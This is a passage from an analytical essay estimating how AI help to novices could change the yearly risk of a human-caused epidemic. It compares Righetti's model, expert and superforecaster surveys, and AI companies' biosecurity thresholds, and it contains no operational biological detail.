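In Righetti's estimate, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to 1.05% (range 0.15% to 12.75%), and the expected toll rises to 14,000 deaths (1,200 to 305,000). Risk rises less than the number of capable people because most of those who gain the ability belong to groups he thinks are less likely to attack. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. The web abstract of his report gives a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

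He estimates that there would be 52,000 expected deaths a year if AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses. Most of that further increase comes from the harm term, because he assumes the average epidemic would then kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

The ten-point threshold is an average treatment effect. An average is appropriate here, even though averages can mislead, because the equation uses the number of people who can succeed, and for a yes-or-no outcome that number can be calculated from the average. One additional success per hundred science graduates would mean 200,000 newly capable people worldwide. Researchers would still need to measure the average precisely enough and in the right population, and no trial so far has done both.

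The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models had not reached the threshold, since the upper limit of its interval for the core tasks was a gain of only 6.9 points. The comparison is loose because that trial was shorter and used simplified tasks.

### Which input drives the answer?

Multiplying the central estimates, without simulating the ranges, gives a yearly chance of about 0.16% today and 1.13% in the AI scenario, close to Righetti's results. The same method shows how much each assumption contributes. In the last three rows, each change adds to the one above it.

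| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Multiple of today's risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| Everyone's laboratory ability rises by 0.2 standard deviations | 0.22% | 1.4 |
| Graduates' success rises by one point, from 1% to 2% | 0.19% | 1.2 |
| Graduates' success rises by ten points, to 11% | 0.47% | 3.0 |
| Biologists' success also doubles to 40%, and everyone else's rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.68% | 4.3 |
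| The two less trained groups also become twice as likely to try | 1.13% | 7.1 |

The ten-point uplift alone triples the risk. Righetti also assumes that the other groups would gain and that people would make more attempts because they know they have a better chance, which accounts for the rest of the sevenfold rise. No uplift trial measures the increase in attempts, which adds more to the yearly risk than the gain among graduates.

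The second row is closest to the argument about small averages. It assumes a normal curve and a uniform shift about the size of the average effect in the laboratory trial, which raises the graduates' success rate from 1% to 1.7% and the biologists' from 20% to 26%. Risk rises by about 40%, or roughly 800 expected deaths a year on Righetti's central figure, even though the effect was not distinguishable from zero in the trial of 153 people. This rise is much smaller than the multipliers that apply at very high thresholds. In his model, the people who contribute most to today's risk aren't near such a threshold, because one in five of them can already succeed.

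Biologists with doctorates, who have been left out of laboratory trials, therefore also matter most when uplift is small. On these figures, they account for about three-quarters of today's risk. If AI made everyone else 1.42 times as likely to succeed, as the trial's pooled estimate suggests for beginners, but didn't help the biologists, total risk would rise by only 11%. If AI doubled the biologists' success rate but didn't help anyone else, total risk would rise by 74%.

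A lower starting rate for novices makes little difference to the added risk if AI raises that rate by a fixed number of percentage points. If only 0.1% of graduates could succeed today, a tenth of Righetti's estimate, a ten-point uplift would still add the same 0.31 percentage points or so to the yearly risk. But if AI multiplied the graduates' rate by 11, the same ratio as in his scenario, the rate would reach only 1.1% and the yearly risk would rise by about 0.03 points. The added risk can therefore differ tenfold depending on whether a trial result carries over as a difference or as a ratio, and no trial has tested which is right for a task this hard.

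Motive can matter even more. Righetti's range for the rate at which biologists attempt an attack runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. With everything else unchanged, today's risk would be 0.05% a year at the low end and 1.2% at the high end, a wider gap than the one between his baseline and his AI scenario. A ten-point uplift among graduates would add 0.31 percentage points in either case, which would multiply the risk by about seven at the low end but raise it by only a quarter at the high end.

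Righetti's own tests, which varied one or two inputs at a time, also show how the inputs interact. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their motive rises to one attempt per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### What forecasters estimate

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then re-estimated it for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities.

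The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. Since every such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a test by the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast then put the risk at 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for the laboratory trial later that year, the median baseline was again 0.3%. People may put less weight on a benchmark once AI has passed it than they expected to beforehand, but this is only suggestive because the two groups differed.

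The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models' weights private and made it hard for users to get round the models' restrictions, and if major economies made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

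This capability is far beyond Righetti's ten points, yet the experts' risk estimate rises only about fourfold. In his model, raising only graduates' success to 50% would multiply the risk by more than ten. The resulting risks are closer, at 1.25% and about 1.7%. The multiples probably differ partly because the experts' baseline includes all human-caused epidemics, and AI help for novices would change the risk of only some of those.

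Parry and colleagues provide a check on how people connect a trial result to risk. The median forecasts for the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it, and both were too high. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%.

The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately weren't much less worried than the group as a whole. They put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.18% before seeing the results and 0.10% after, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for the whole group. Disagreement about beginners' laboratory skill therefore seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement about risk.

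The forecasters thought a fivefold gain in a future trial would only about double the risk, and Righetti's model gives almost the same answer. If everyone without a biology doctorate became five times as likely to succeed and nothing else changed, his total would about double, because most of today's risk comes from people such a trial doesn't study.

| Source | Event | Baseline, per year | With AI |
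|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone-wolf epidemic, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% if AI adds ten points and helps with planning |
| His 11 reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% under the same assumption |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% if 25% finish with AI and 5% without |

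These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Righetti took several of his inputs from the institute's survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. His reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, read his reasoning in a draft before giving their own figures, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

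### How companies turn uplift into a decision

The public definitions AI companies use to decide what to do about a model rely on descriptions instead of an expected number of deaths. Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in February 2026. According to *CB Threat Models*, a web page that reproduces the policy's definitions, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. The page reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold.

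That definition doesn't include a multiple or a number of percentage points, and it is unclear whether "significantly" refers to the typical person or the few who gain most. OpenAI similarly warned in 2025 that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Under either wording, a rise in success from 1% to 2% could count because the rate doubles, or not count because 98% of people would still fail.

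Anthropic has since changed its description of the higher threshold, CB-2. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a note from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Under version 3.3, the test is whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that doubled a trained team's chance of success without replacing any of its members might meet the threshold under one wording and not the other. That kind of help is central to the argument about small averages.

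Evaluators do look beyond the average. Anthropic's graders checked whether any single plan was likely to succeed, and OpenAI counted high scorers in its 2024 trial. But in a group of ten, the best performer represents roughly the top tenth of the population, and the people who worry biosecurity researchers may be far rarer than that.

OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Righetti concludes that his AI scenario meets this definition. His estimate of 12,000 extra deaths fits the first criterion, though his $100 billion in damage falls short of the second. But the definition describes how bad an outcome would be, whereas the 12,000 is an average over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which millions die. A company that wants to compare rare disasters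 with common harms could reasonably choose to treat the two as equivalent.

In his post for METR, he recommends that companies decide beforehand which trial results would trigger safeguards, and build the safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous questions probably took months to develop, so a company that waited for the result might have to delay a release or release the model without them.

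### Do the numbers mean anything?

The simplest objection is that the inputs are guesses. Righetti's equation clearly sets out how AI would raise the risk, as Peppin and colleagues had asked, and a critic can change any figure in it and see the result. But nobody can test the motive input against data, and he says its uncertainty will be harder to reduce than that of the other inputs. His estimate of the chance that a release would cause an epidemic rests mainly on conversations he can't publish, and forecasters were split into two camps about that chance. He also assumes that would-be attackers are as likely to succeed as other people with the same education, except that he adjusts for how soon they would give up.

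Multiplying uncertain inputs makes the result more uncertain than any of them. For Righetti's reviewers, the median 90% range covered about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. A range that wide can support very different policies. Some of this uncertainty cancels out in the ratio between the two scenarios, because AI doesn't change inputs such as the deaths per epidemic. But the ratio still depends on who is motivated. If everyone capable of an attack were equally likely to try, the gains in laboratory success would raise the risk about ninefold instead of 4.3-fold.

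Righetti's figure of 2,000 expected deaths is close to the median of his simulated results. If the results follow a log-normal curve, the wide ranges make their average about four times as high, at around 8,000, because a few simulations with frequent attempts and deadly epidemics raise it. The average is the right measure of expected harm, but it depends most on the combinations of inputs that people find hardest to believe.

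"Seven times the risk" sounds worse than "one percentage point a year", but both describe the same estimate. At 0.15% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 1.5%, and at 1.05% it is about 10%. A 10% chance is alarming for an event that might kill millions, though most likely no such epidemic would occur in that decade. The uniform shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise the risk by about 0.07 percentage points a year, or one additional epidemic every 1,500 years.

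A decade without an attack would only slightly favour the lower estimate, because such a decade would have a probability of about 98.5% if the risk were 0.15% a year and 90% if it were 1.05%.
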